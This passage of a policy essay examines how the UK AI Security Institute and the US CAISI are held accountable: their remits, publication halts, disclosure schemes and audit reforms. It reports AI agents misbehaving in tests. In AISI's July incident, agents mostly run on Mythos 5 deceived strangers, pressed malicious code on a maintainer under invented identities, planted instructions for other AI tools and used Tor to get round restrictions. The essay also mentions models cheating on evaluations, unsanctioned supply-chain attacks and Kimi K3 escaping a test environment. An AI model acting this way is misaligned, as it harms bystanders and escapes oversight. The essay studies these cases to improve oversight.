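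The case shows how attractive officials with government experience are to developers, and AISI's staff are surely attractive to them too. It is not evidence that anyone at AISI has been lenient, because ARIA doesn't test models. A ban on lobbying former colleagues would deter fewer AISI recruits than a ban on joining a developer at all, and would address much of the danger.

### What a narrow remit leaves untested

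Kyle justified AISI's narrower remit as a focus on the most serious risks, and its output in the first ten months of 2026 reflects this. Of about 40 posts on its website, around ten were mainly about cyber ability or cyber defence. Only three were mainly about how AI affects ordinary users and workers. The three covered productivity at work, whether chatbots flatter users, and whether chatbots admit to being machines. Counting posts is a crude measure of effort, but the difference is large.

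Specialising has helped AISI, which could hardly have built its simulated networks with two or three people. But critics worried that the institutes might neglect fairness and bias, as Araujo and colleagues recorded in 2024. Skill in one subject also transfers poorly to others. AISI found that a model's performance varied greatly even between areas of cyber-security, so a reassuring result in one area is weak evidence about another, and even weaker evidence about discrimination.

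The institutes may also be moving towards cyber-security because models' abilities are easier to measure there. In many cyber tests, the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system, so scoring is automatic and unambiguous. Nobody can safely test whether a model would help to cause an epidemic, so testers have to use harmless substitutes and then show that the substitutes are good ones, which takes longer. The public evidence of AISI's competence comes mostly from cyber-security, where competence is easiest to demonstrate, so citizens should be more cautious about its judgement of biological risks.

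One answer is to leave AISI's remit unchanged and share its methods with other regulators. An equality regulator, for example, would need its own experts on discrimination, but it could borrow AISI's software and engineers to run the tests.

### Borrowing expertise

Specialists on secondment, who work at an institute temporarily before returning to their employers, bring in knowledge quickly. Those from AI developers also have divided loyalties, because their next promotion depends on the company they are testing. Universities, intelligence agencies and other countries' institutes are safer sources of secondees. The UK and US institutes agreed in 2024 to exchange experts, and AISI's previous director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

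Institutes could also use contractors. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* announced that the company, which sells training data to AI developers, would design tests with the American institute and run them for developers. Scale argued that governments would otherwise need costly testing facilities of their own. Developers could choose whether to share the results with the institute, so they could withhold bad ones. In June 2025 the developer Meta bought 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive. A contractor with such ties has the same conflict of interest as the auditors whom Gujarat's factories paid.

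Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with an employee's access, could address risks that now emerge early. Leading developers promised to admit them in September 2026. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims and report publicly. Apollo does such evaluations itself, so it stands to gain from demand for them. It also warns that the plan may achieve little if evaluators lack access and resources, or if nobody acts on their findings. AISI could take part, but a small team would see a great deal of one company and might come to depend on it.

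Countries can also pool their work. The international network of institutes has ten members, and the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) marks the completion of its first guidance document. Shared guidance saves small institutes from inventing methods of their own. But if two institutes each find 60% of the serious faults in a model, they will together find

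1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%

only if they search independently. If they run identical tests, the figure stays close to 60%. The network would do best to share the tools and the standards for reporting, while leaving each institute to devise some of its own attacks.

### Testing the testers

Blind retests would show how reliable the institutes' findings are. A second team would get the same version of the model and the same question, without knowing the first team's answer. The retests should include models in which the first team found nothing, because a mistake there is the most dangerous to the public. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, NIST, CAISI's parent agency, launched a related programme in July that tests models on sequestered data, which developers can't see and so can't train on.

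An institute can also be tested with planted faults. Suppose a developer hides 20 serious faults in a version of its model that it will never release, and AISI finds 14. Its success rate is 70%, though with only 20 faults the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%. Repeating the exercise every year would show whether AISI was keeping up with the models. But the planted faults would need to resemble natural ones, and the developer's engineers might not think of the kinds that surprise everybody.

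A count of the serious faults that come to light after an institute has tested a model would avoid that problem. If AISI found 18 serious faults before a release, and others found 6 more over the next year that had been there all along, AISI caught

18 / (18 + 6) = 75%

of the known faults. The true share would be lower, because some faults stay hidden, and researchers look much harder at popular models than at obscure ones. A trend would be more informative than any single figure. If the share fell from 75% to 50% over three years while outsiders searched about as hard as before, the testers would be falling behind.

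Anyone judging AISI by the faults later found in a model would also need to know whether it had tested for them. Missing a fault it tested for suggests a lack of skill, while a fault in a subject it doesn't test suggests that its remit is too narrow. Outsiders could tell which was the case only if AISI published what it had looked for in each model, including the tests that found nothing.

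## Who decides what the public is told?

Even an accurate report of a serious fault doesn't inform the public if someone blocks its publication. In June 2026, American officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. AISI still publishes results, including some that embarrassed developers it relies on for access to models, but it chooses which results to release.

### A missing page and an undisclosed framework

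On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced CAISI's testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By the following Monday the link to the announcement led to an error message, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link later redirected to CAISI's site. The department gave no explanation, according to Transformer.

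The removal hid very little, because the press had already covered the announcement. A spokesperson had also told Axios that CAISI had updated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). But none of the five agreements seems to be public, so the deleted page was the closest thing citizens had to the agreements' terms.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal cyber defence agency, 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well models can carry out cyber-attacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to those models.

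The review period can be very short. Developers can provide access for "up to 30 days", so giving access for one day meets the terms. The period ends when the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, who may get it well before the public. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* mentions an earlier draft that reportedly allowed 90 days. The order also rules out using the framework to create a compulsory licence.

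Under the order, the agencies share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the government must respect nondisclosure requirements when it receives a model. The order doesn't provide for telling the public the results, but it doesn't require CAISI to stop publishing, and it requires secrecy only for the cyber benchmarking.

The 60 days ended on 1 August, and two days later the White House announced that the framework was final. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start. Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, sued for the records and received 132 pages. According to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the pages revealed the framework only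 "very partly".

### The reported halt

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo relays that Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, was one of those officials. CAISI would continue to test models and work with other agencies.

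The instruction reportedly came amid fears that criminals could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. No official seems to have given that reason in public. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI plans.

Some critics of the halt accept that the security worries are real. Senator Budd, a Republican, praised the NSA's expertise in a letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026) but asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", because its results help other researchers and inform businesses about unsafe models.

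The halt may have done harm within days. The export controls of 12 June led Anthropic to switch off two models, and the company disputed how serious the weakness behind the controls was. CAISI could have helped settle the dispute because, according to Transformer, it seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown. But CAISI published no assessment, and customers lost the models without seeing any government evidence.

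The reported reason for the pause was also temporary. If CAISI only had to wait for the order to take effect, it could perhaps have resumed publishing in August, when the White House finished the framework. In November the Associated Press was still reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

### What CAISI published before and after June

The Associated Press overstated CAISI's silence. The table lists the assessments of named models that CAISI has published since 2024, along with some of its recent guidance. CAISI published the first two assessments under its old name.

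| Date | Publication | Developer's country |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the UK | United States |
| December 2024 | Test of OpenAI's o1, with the UK | United States |
| September 2025 | Evaluation of several DeepSeek models | China |
| Late 2025 | Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking | China |
| May 2026 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | China |
| 17 July 2026 | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | China |
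| 23 July 2026 | Assessment of Kimi K3, with the UK | China |
| October 2026 | Guidance on AI agents that act outside their instructions | None |
| 24 November 2026 | Draft guidance on measuring "uplift" | None |

CAISI published two assessments of Chinese models within seven weeks of the reported halt, so the instruction either left out Chinese models or allowed exceptions. CAISI has also kept publishing methods. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on how to measure how much more someone can do with a model than without it. But CAISI seems to have published no new assessment of a named model since July.

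The last published full assessment of an American model appears to be the o1 test, almost eighteen months before the halt, so the halt did not interrupt anything the public was receiving about American models. NIST counted more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026. Even if that total includes all five of the public reports up to then, CAISI had published fewer than one in eight. Most of what the public knows about CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent comes from OpenAI.

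CAISI also reports on American and Chinese models differently. The text of *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" but doesn't name them. Kimi K3 got an average of 17 steps into a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the U.S. models. In 41 other tasks, Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the U.S. models managed it in about 20. CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment (2026) did name American models, but only for comparison. It rated GLM-5.2 as similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber ability, both of which were several months old.

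Some of this has an innocent explanation. CAISI can test open-weight models without promising a developer confidentiality, while the most capable American models are closed, and CAISI sees them early only by agreement. But the institute published its o1 results in 2024 under such an agreement. The British record used to be lopsided in the other direction. Until 2026, AISI's publications covered only American systems, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, written by a former State Department official.

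Fear of helping attackers does not explain the pattern well. Any criminal could read in the Kimi K3 assessment that the model had completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards had not stopped it. The model's weights were due to go online within days. An official whose main concern was keeping useful information from attackers would have withheld the report. CAISI presumably published it because companies choosing a model needed this information, and they need it about American models too.

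Politics explains more, but not everything. Unflattering results about Chinese models suit the administration, and when CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, NIST quoted Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as saying it was clear that "American AI dominates". But reports on Chinese models have also stalled. The former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, and that the Commerce Department then held the results for months because its leaders could not decide what to do.

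### Findings on propaganda

In August the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI no longer published results on Chinese models' manipulation of content. The record mostly supports him. CAISI used to ask models about subjects that are politically sensitive in China and measure what share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points their answers agreed with. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English.

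CAISI (2026) aimed to assess GLM-5.2's capabilities, security and safeguards, but its summary of the findings contains no propaganda score. CAISI therefore dropped the score between the Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2 reports, either before or after the June instruction. The Kimi K3 report has no score either, but that is weaker evidence, since the two institutes ran only a selection of cyber tests on a week-old model. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI stopped measuring propaganda or only stopped publishing the results. The subject is still part of its job, since NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists "malign foreign influence" among the things it assesses.

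Security is a poor reason for leaving out how often a model repeats the Party's line. That information would help a school choose a chatbot and is of no use to a hacker. A staff shortage is a more plausible excuse for such a small institute.

### AISI and the developers it depends on

On 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks without permission in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install.

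This is close to the hardest test of an institute that needs a developer's goodwill, because few customers want a model that attacks strangers without permission. AISI published even though news of the White House's request to OpenAI and Anthropic had broken four days earlier, which made publication even riskier.

AISI has also reported that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. In October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack during one of AISI's tests, and in February it described an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

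But these reports don't show how much AISI leaves out. It studied more than 30 systems in the two years to December 2025, and the titles and summaries of its blog posts from that time name only five that it evaluated. Others may appear in the full text or in developers' own safety documents, where the developer chooses the words. Selective publication can mislead readers even if every published report is accurate. Suppose that one model in five has a serious problem, and that an institute publishes 90% of its reassuring results and 10% of its alarming ones. The chance that a model with no published report has a serious problem is then

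(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

The institute's silence would alarm a reader who knew its habits, but most readers would not know that a test had happened and would assume that all was well.

Outsiders also don't know how much influence developers have over the reports, or whether AISI's agreements let a developer see a report in advance, ask for changes or delay it. The finding about GPT-6 Astra came 25 days after OpenAI began to release the model. AISI may have needed that time for the tests, or OpenAI may have spent some of it reading a draft.

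It would be reasonable to give a developer a short time to review a report before publication, so that it can correct mistakes and point out trade secrets, but a long review could make the report useless. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so if it had held up a report on GPT-6 Astra until six weeks after that model's release, the report would have described the company's newest model for only four weeks. A good agreement would give the developer a fixed period to comment, perhaps two weeks, and no power to block publication.

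### What secrecy protects

Secrecy is easiest to justify for working methods of attack. If a tester finds a way past a model's safeguards and the developer needs ten days to fix it, publishing at once gives criminals ten days to use it. Computer security researchers usually tell the company first and publish later, often after 90 days. In September 2025 the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre examined how far that practice could work for AI safeguards. The practice works worst for open-weight models, because nobody can fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

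Test questions also need protection, or developers could train their models on them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that CAISI and the company Scale AI developed and kept from models. Scale still reported results for about 30 models, the best of which answered roughly 67% of the questions accurately. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a dangerous use. Institutes can therefore publish test results while keeping the questions secret.

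A test result alone helps attackers much less. A criminal looking for the most capable model can identify it from developers' advertising. The result may help defenders more, as it did in December, when the National Cyber Security Centre used AISI's findings to advise organisations on their old systems.

Supporters of the June order could reply that the government can protect people without telling them anything. The White House also ordered a clearinghouse to find weaknesses in software and distribute the fixes, and told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities improve their cyber defences. A patient in one of those hospitals is safer even if she never reads an assessment. This is a good answer as long as the protection works, but she cannot check whether it does. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so its director may sometimes prefer to leave a weakness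 unfixed.

### Graded disclosure

An institute could tell different people different amounts. The table sketches one way to do it.

| Who receives it | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything, including working attacks | At once |
| Committee of legislators with security clearance | The full results of every evaluation, published or not | Every three months |
| Hospitals, banks and other likely targets | Advice on protecting themselves | As soon as it is ready |
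| Public | The model's name, the subjects tested, a grade for each, and whether the developer has fixed the faults | Within 30 days of release |
| Public | Methods and detailed results | After 90 days, unless a named official gives a reason for delay |

The grades would need fixed definitions, such as "completed a simulated attack on a company network in at least half of its attempts". Otherwise a minister could ask for milder wording. The 90-day rule makes whoever wants secrecy argue for it, instead of leaving whoever wants to publish to argue against a pause with no end date.

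Britain already has a committee that could do this work, the Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of MPs and peers who can see secret material. The prime minister can remove sensitive passages from its reports, but the committee has to disclose any removal. The intelligence committees in Congress also handle classified material.

Such a committee could check for selective publication without revealing secrets. Suppose an institute has completed 40 evaluations and published 10. If two of the published evaluations and 15 of the unpublished ones found a serious problem, the committee could announce that the rate was 20% for the published evaluations and 50% for the rest. Citizens would know that the published reports gave too favorable a picture, and attackers would learn nothing about any particular model.

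### What would settle the question

In the American case, the most useful document would be the June instruction, if anyone wrote it down. An instruction that covered only findings useful to attackers, and only until developers had fixed the faults, would support the security explanation, while an exemption for Chinese models would support the political one. A records request like Protect Democracy's might produce the text, though the government could withhold it as classified.

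Even without the document, GPT-6 Astra provides a way to test whether security explains CAISI's silence. AISI has already published its finding about the model's unsanctioned attacks. If CAISI found the same thing, it could publish its results in similar terms without telling attackers anything new, and continued silence would be hard to attribute to security. CAISI could also say whether it measured GLM-5.2's agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and, if it did, release the score.

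AISI could publish the publication terms of its agreements and a list of completed evaluations. For each evaluation, the list would need to show when testing ended, when the developer saw the results, and when the public did. If reassuring results took 15 days on average to reach the public and alarming ones took 45, somebody would probably be delaying the bad news. Alarming results may take longer to check, though, so AISI would also have to record how much of the delay came from its own testers and how much from developers or ministers.

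## Who watches the institutes?

Citizens who don't think it's worth their time to study AI developers will usually feel the same about studying the institute that monitors them. In the earlier example, spending ten hours on a safety report brought the reader an expected gain of one penny. Checking on an institute might be quicker, because one institute covers several developers, but even ten minutes of the reader's time, valued at £10 an hour, is worth £1.67, or 167 times that penny. A committee of MPs could check on the institute for everybody, but then somebody would have to check on the committee, and somebody else would have to check on them. Alchian and Demsetz ended this regress by letting the last monitor keep the profits, but AISI and CAISI don't make profits.

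### Patrols, alarms and mutual guards

In 1984 the American political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz tried to explain why Congress seemed to neglect the agencies it had created. Legislators can oversee an agency like a police patrol, inspecting a sample of its work themselves. Or they can rely on fire alarms, giving citizens and interest groups rights such as access to documents and a hearing in court, and stepping in when somebody complains. McCubbins and Schwartz thought that Congress mostly relied on alarms and was right to. On patrol, legislators spend much of their time inspecting work that has nothing wrong with it, while alarms take little effort from them and lead them to problems that somebody cares about.

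Alarms help to end the regress, because millions of citizens can stay uninformed as long as a few people with larger stakes pay attention. With AI, the people with the largest stakes mostly want the same thing. If AISI wrongly reports that a model is dangerous, the developer might lose £40 million in sales, and it will complain the same day. If AISI reports that a dangerous model is safe, and the error costs each of 70 million residents £1 in expected harm, the total loss is £70 million. But no resident will notice, and the developer has no reason to mention it. An institute that learns of its errors only through complaints will learn to avoid wrongly calling models dangerous, but not to avoid wrongly calling them safe.

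In his 2007 Nobel Prize lecture, "But Who Will Guard the Guardians?", the economist Leonid Hurwicz argued that the chain of guardians need not go on forever, because guardians can guard one another. If two officials can each expose the other's misconduct, and each would lose by keeping quiet about it, neither needs a superior to watch them. The arrangement fails if the two gain more by covering for each other, or if one powerful person can pressure both. Hurwicz also allowed for people who would intervene for ethical reasons, at some personal sacrifice.

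Public audit in Britain already works roughly like this. The National Audit Office examines government departments, and a commission of MPs appoints an outside firm to audit the National Audit Office.

### The checks and their record

The table lists the main checks on the two institutes and what each seems to have done by early December 2026.

| Who can check | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers and senior officials | Narrowed its remit and moved it to the Cabinet Office | Rewrote its remit, dropped a director within days, reportedly told it to stop publishing |
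| Legislators | Questioned ministers about its remit and its access to models | Wrote letters to the administration |
| State auditors | No public audit of its testing | No public audit of its testing |
| Freedom-of-information requests | Nothing notable | 132 pages on the testing framework, after a lawsuit |
| Courts | No known ruling | The lawsuit over those pages |
| Press | Revealed that it lacked Mythos 5.1, and the White House request | Revealed the halt to publication |
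| Other institutes | Joint tests with CAISI | Joint tests with AISI |

Ministers have by far the most power over the institutes. They have used it often, but mostly to change what the institutes do, and there is little public sign of a minister asking whether the tests were any good.

Parliamentary committees have done more. Chi Onwurah's committee got Kyle to explain AISI's new name, and the business committee's November report criticised the lack of any legal right of access to models. By convention the government replies to such reports within two months, so its answer is due around the middle of January 2027. But these inquiries were about what AISI is for and what it has access to. A committee that wanted to know how well AISI tests models would run into the rule that British civil servants give evidence to MPs on behalf of their minister.

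The National Audit Office and its American counterpart, the Government Accountability Office, have the independence and the access to official records needed to inspect AI institutes regularly. The British auditors are not allowed to question the merits of government policy, so they couldn't object to ministers dropping bias from AISI's remit. They could examine whether AISI finds enough faults to justify £66 million a year, and whether it runs its tests safely. Neither office seems to have published such a study of an AI institute.

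Freedom-of-information laws cover both institutes but exempt national security information and commercial secrets, and the most useful documents, such as testing agreements and unpublished results, will often fall under one of these exemptions. A judge can decide whether an official withheld a document unlawfully, but it would be much harder to get a ruling that a test was badly designed, because no law sets a standard for test design.

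When AISI and CAISI test a model together, each sees something of how the other works, which is close to what Hurwicz had in mind. But a joint report carries both names, so each institute would embarrass itself by exposing the other's failings. AISI also needs the US government's consent to see American models, so it is unlikely to criticize an American agency.

### Two letters from Congress

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the administration on 26 June, 17 days after the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing. His only source for the halt was the Journal's article. He addressed the letter to Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios in the White House and sent only a copy to Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI. Budd apparently thought the White House was making the decisions.

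Budd asked no questions and set no deadline in his letter, so the administration had little to answer, and no reply seems to be public. CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models three and four weeks after the letter. Budd had praised its public comparisons of Chinese and American models, so his letter may have helped, though CAISI may have planned to publish the assessments anyway.

Khanna's letter to Lutnick was more demanding. The House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), the Democratic members of a committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, published it on 13 August. Khanna wanted answers to four questions by 1 September:

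1. What justified ousting Burns and Fall, removing documents about the testing agreements, and blocking CAISI's reports on models?
2. What would the department do about the weak safeguards of the Chinese model Kimi K3, and how would it prevent similar incidents with later Chinese models?
3. How would it measure and reduce the risks of advanced Chinese open-weight models while CAISI had no permanent director?
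4. Would CAISI test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship?

The question about dismissals and deletions matters most to citizens, but Khanna made it easy to dodge. He asked why the White House had ousted Fall after writing on the previous page that Fall had resigned. His point about propaganda was stronger, because the administration's own AI Action Plan tells CAISI to study how far Chinese models agree with the Party's talking points. But the plan tells CAISI to publish the results only "as appropriate", which leaves the department free to publish nothing.

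Lutnick does not seem to have replied publicly. CAISI still had an acting director in early November, and it seems to have published no propaganda score since Khanna wrote. As a member of the minority party, Khanna couldn't force a reply. From January 2027 the Democrats will control the House and its committees, which can issue subpoenas.

Khanna also cited outside researchers who reported in August, a few weeks after AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment, that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet. Outsiders could check the institutes' work because Kimi K3 is an open-weight model. With a closed American model, they would have had to rely on the institutes or the developer.

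Congress often has to rely on outsiders for its facts. Chris Painter, president of METR, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that policymakers needed reliable information about what AI systems had done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). A public body such as CAISI would be a more obvious source of that information than METR.

### What reporters found

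Both letters began with press reports. Khanna cited only journalists, including some at the Washington Post, Axios and the Wall Street Journal, for the claims in his question about dismissals and deletions.

Without them, a citizen could still have learned from official sources that CAISI had changed directors and had assessed two Chinese models in July. The halt to publication would have been almost impossible to notice, because CAISI had gone so long without publishing a full assessment of an American model that a few more months would have looked normal. The reason for Burns's removal, the request to OpenAI and Anthropic to keep models from AISI, and the informal reporting to the White House would probably have stayed hidden too.

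Publicity has had mixed results. American officials reportedly reversed their position on AISI's access 17 days after Politico revealed the request. But after a newspaper, a senator and a congressman raised the alarm about CAISI's reports, the Associated Press still described the institute as silent in November. The British government wanted AISI's access restored and had something to offer in return, while nobody with similar influence has pressed for CAISI to publish. McCubbins and Schwartz assumed that legislators would respond to an alarm because voters would reward them for it, but few voters will reward a senator for getting a technical report published.

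Alarms in the press also depend on insiders who will talk to reporters, perhaps for the ethical reasons that Hurwicz described. American law protects federal employees who reveal gross mismanagement or a danger to the public, but not those who give classified information to a newspaper. Trump's June order classified the government's measurements of models' cyber abilities, so CAISI's staff can now safely reveal less. Reporters also notice a sacking more easily than a badly designed test.

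### AISI's own incident

AISI had to report on its own failure in the summer of 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, staff were comparing an existing simulated network with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. They had given the AI agents open internet access, partly so the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs went beyond the simulation and took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

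In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Agents also sent deceptive messages to strangers, planted instructions where other people's AI tools might follow them, and left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same task. AISI found no evidence of real harm but admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

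Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. But the alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran. The agent had used Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub, the website that hosts the software project. If it had used an ordinary connection, AISI might have taken much longer to notice. AISI found the other affected runs only by going back through its records.

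AISI listed several mistakes of its own. In some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution. Nobody had specifically told the agents not to deceive people or misuse the internet. Staff had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker and hadn't reconsidered it quickly enough.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its account on 4 August, a week after the alert, and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. On 1 October it announced that it could resume most of its testing. With support from the National Cyber Security Centre, it had tightened the agents' internet access, started to monitor evaluations as they ran, and reassessed how it designed them.

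### Who has reviewed the incident

In August the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that it intended to work with METR on an independent review and that they were still settling the scope. No such review seems to have appeared, and AISI's list of posts did not include one in mid-November. METR has agreed to investigate four other incidents, which happened during cyber tests that another company built for Anthropic's models. Anthropic has said that AISI's incident is not one of the four.

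Two analyses of AISI's incident appeared on 23 October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported AISI's experiments with simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the developer's analysis of the same behaviour.

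Readers could easily mistake this for outside scrutiny. Anthropic called AISI's work an "independent report", and AISI (2026) wrote that Anthropic had done its analysis independently. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, described the two as a "joint review". The institute and the company worked separately, but AISI ran the test and Anthropic built the model, so both had a stake in the findings.

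AISI and Anthropic do at least have conflicting interests, since AISI looks better if the model was to blame and Anthropic looks better if the test was. This is the closest thing in the institutes' record to Hurwicz's mutual guards, and each analysis is most believable where it hurts its own side. According to Kumari, Anthropic restarted the model from one point in the record of the original run, and it began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in other developers' models, which suggests AISI could have foreseen the behaviour.

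Both analyses are about the model, though. Nobody outside AISI seems to have published an examination of AISI's own decisions, including who approved open internet access and who should have reconsidered it. AISI wrote in August that it was auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour. An outsider ought to check that audit especially, because AISI has the most to lose if it finds that it missed earlier incidents.

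A review by METR would be worth much less if AISI could control the text. METR wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on terms that let Anthropic veto publication or cut any passage. Anthropic cut nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments. But a reviewer who knows that the organization under review has a veto may soften criticism without being asked.

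METR (2026) disclosed security problems of its own. In March, attackers stole one of its access keys and ran up a large bill on public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR investigated with its own security consultants and concluded that nothing sensitive had leaked. Citizens who rely on METR to check AISI are therefore still relying on an organisation's account of itself.

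The United States used to have a body for this kind of inquiry, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in which officials and private experts investigated major hacks. In 2024 it blamed Microsoft for a series of avoidable failures. According to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), the Trump administration cut the board in January 2025.

### What self-reporting proves

AISI deserves some credit for publishing within a week, and in more detail than it had to. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the technical report is 35 pages long. But the incident would have been hard to hide. AISI had to tell GitHub so that the two could remove what the agents had left behind, GitHub's users had seen the fake identities, and Anthropic and OpenAI knew their models were involved.

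How much a disclosure proves depends on what a less honest institute would have done. Suppose that a candid institute would disclose such an incident 95% of the time, and that an evasive one would do so 60% of the time because it expected the news to get out. A citizen who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now put the chance that AISI is candid at

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61%

If nobody outside had known, and an evasive institute would have admitted it only 10% of the time, the chance would be 90%. AISI's admissions of things only it knew, such as that staff had been slow to reconsider internet access, are therefore more convincing evidence of candour.

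Self-reporting also covers only what an institute has noticed. AISI put the incident in a flattering light, calling it "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", although the evaluation was designed to compare two simulated networks and the security team came across the behaviour by accident. The press mostly followed AISI's lead. Scientific American's headline, for example, made the agents its subject: *AI agents went rogue again*. Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show how powerful developers' tools had become. That is hard to believe of AISI, which lost about two months of its riskiest testing, but an outside review would have answered the suspicion better than AISI's word.

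### Making the institutes answerable

The easiest reform would be to publish the institutes' agreements with developers, since outsiders could then warn the public when either side broke a specific promise. Publishing the terms of any METR review would help in the same way, as would a written statement of who gives CAISI its orders.

Fixed terms would make it harder for a government to replace a director who publishes unwelcome results. AISI has had at least three directors since 2023. There is no sign that politics drove any of the changes, but citizens can't easily tell whether it did. Britain must hold an election at least every five years, so a director with a seven-year term would outlast any one Parliament. The head of the National Audit Office serves a single ten-year term.

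Protecting an institute's director from dismissal would be harder in the United States. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a law that protected the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal, so Congress probably couldn't protect a director of CAISI. It could require the president to explain a dismissal in advance. A law already requires him to give 30 days' notice before he removes an inspector general, an official who audits a department from inside. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without that notice, and a judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone.

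An independent audit would be the closest thing to a police patrol. The National Audit Office could choose and pay outside experts to check a random sample of AISI's evaluations, which would keep AISI from picking a lenient reviewer. The experts could work mostly from the records of each test, so they would rarely need fresh access to a model. Imagine that AISI completes 40 evaluations a year, that 4 contain a serious error, and that the auditors check 8. They miss all the errors only if every flawed evaluation is among the 32 they leave out, so the chance of finding at least one is

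1 − (32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 61%

Over three years it rises to about 94%. The calculation assumes that the experts recognise an error when they see one, and many of the people who can do this work for AISI, METR or the developers. Specialists from another country's institute could help, much as foreign auditors review the work of the Government Accountability Office.

As a last reform, the institutes could be required to tell a legislative committee about any serious incident within a week, and about any instruction from ministers or officials to withhold, delay or change a finding. CAISI's director would then have had to report the June halt, if officials ordered it as the Journal described, and Budd would not have had to rely on a newspaper. The committee could hear the details in private and announce publicly that an instruction was given.

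A reporting duty can discourage staff from looking hard for incidents if every incident leads to a hostile hearing. A committee could avoid assigning blame, as air accident investigators do, or at least treat incidents that an institute reports promptly more gently than those it hides.

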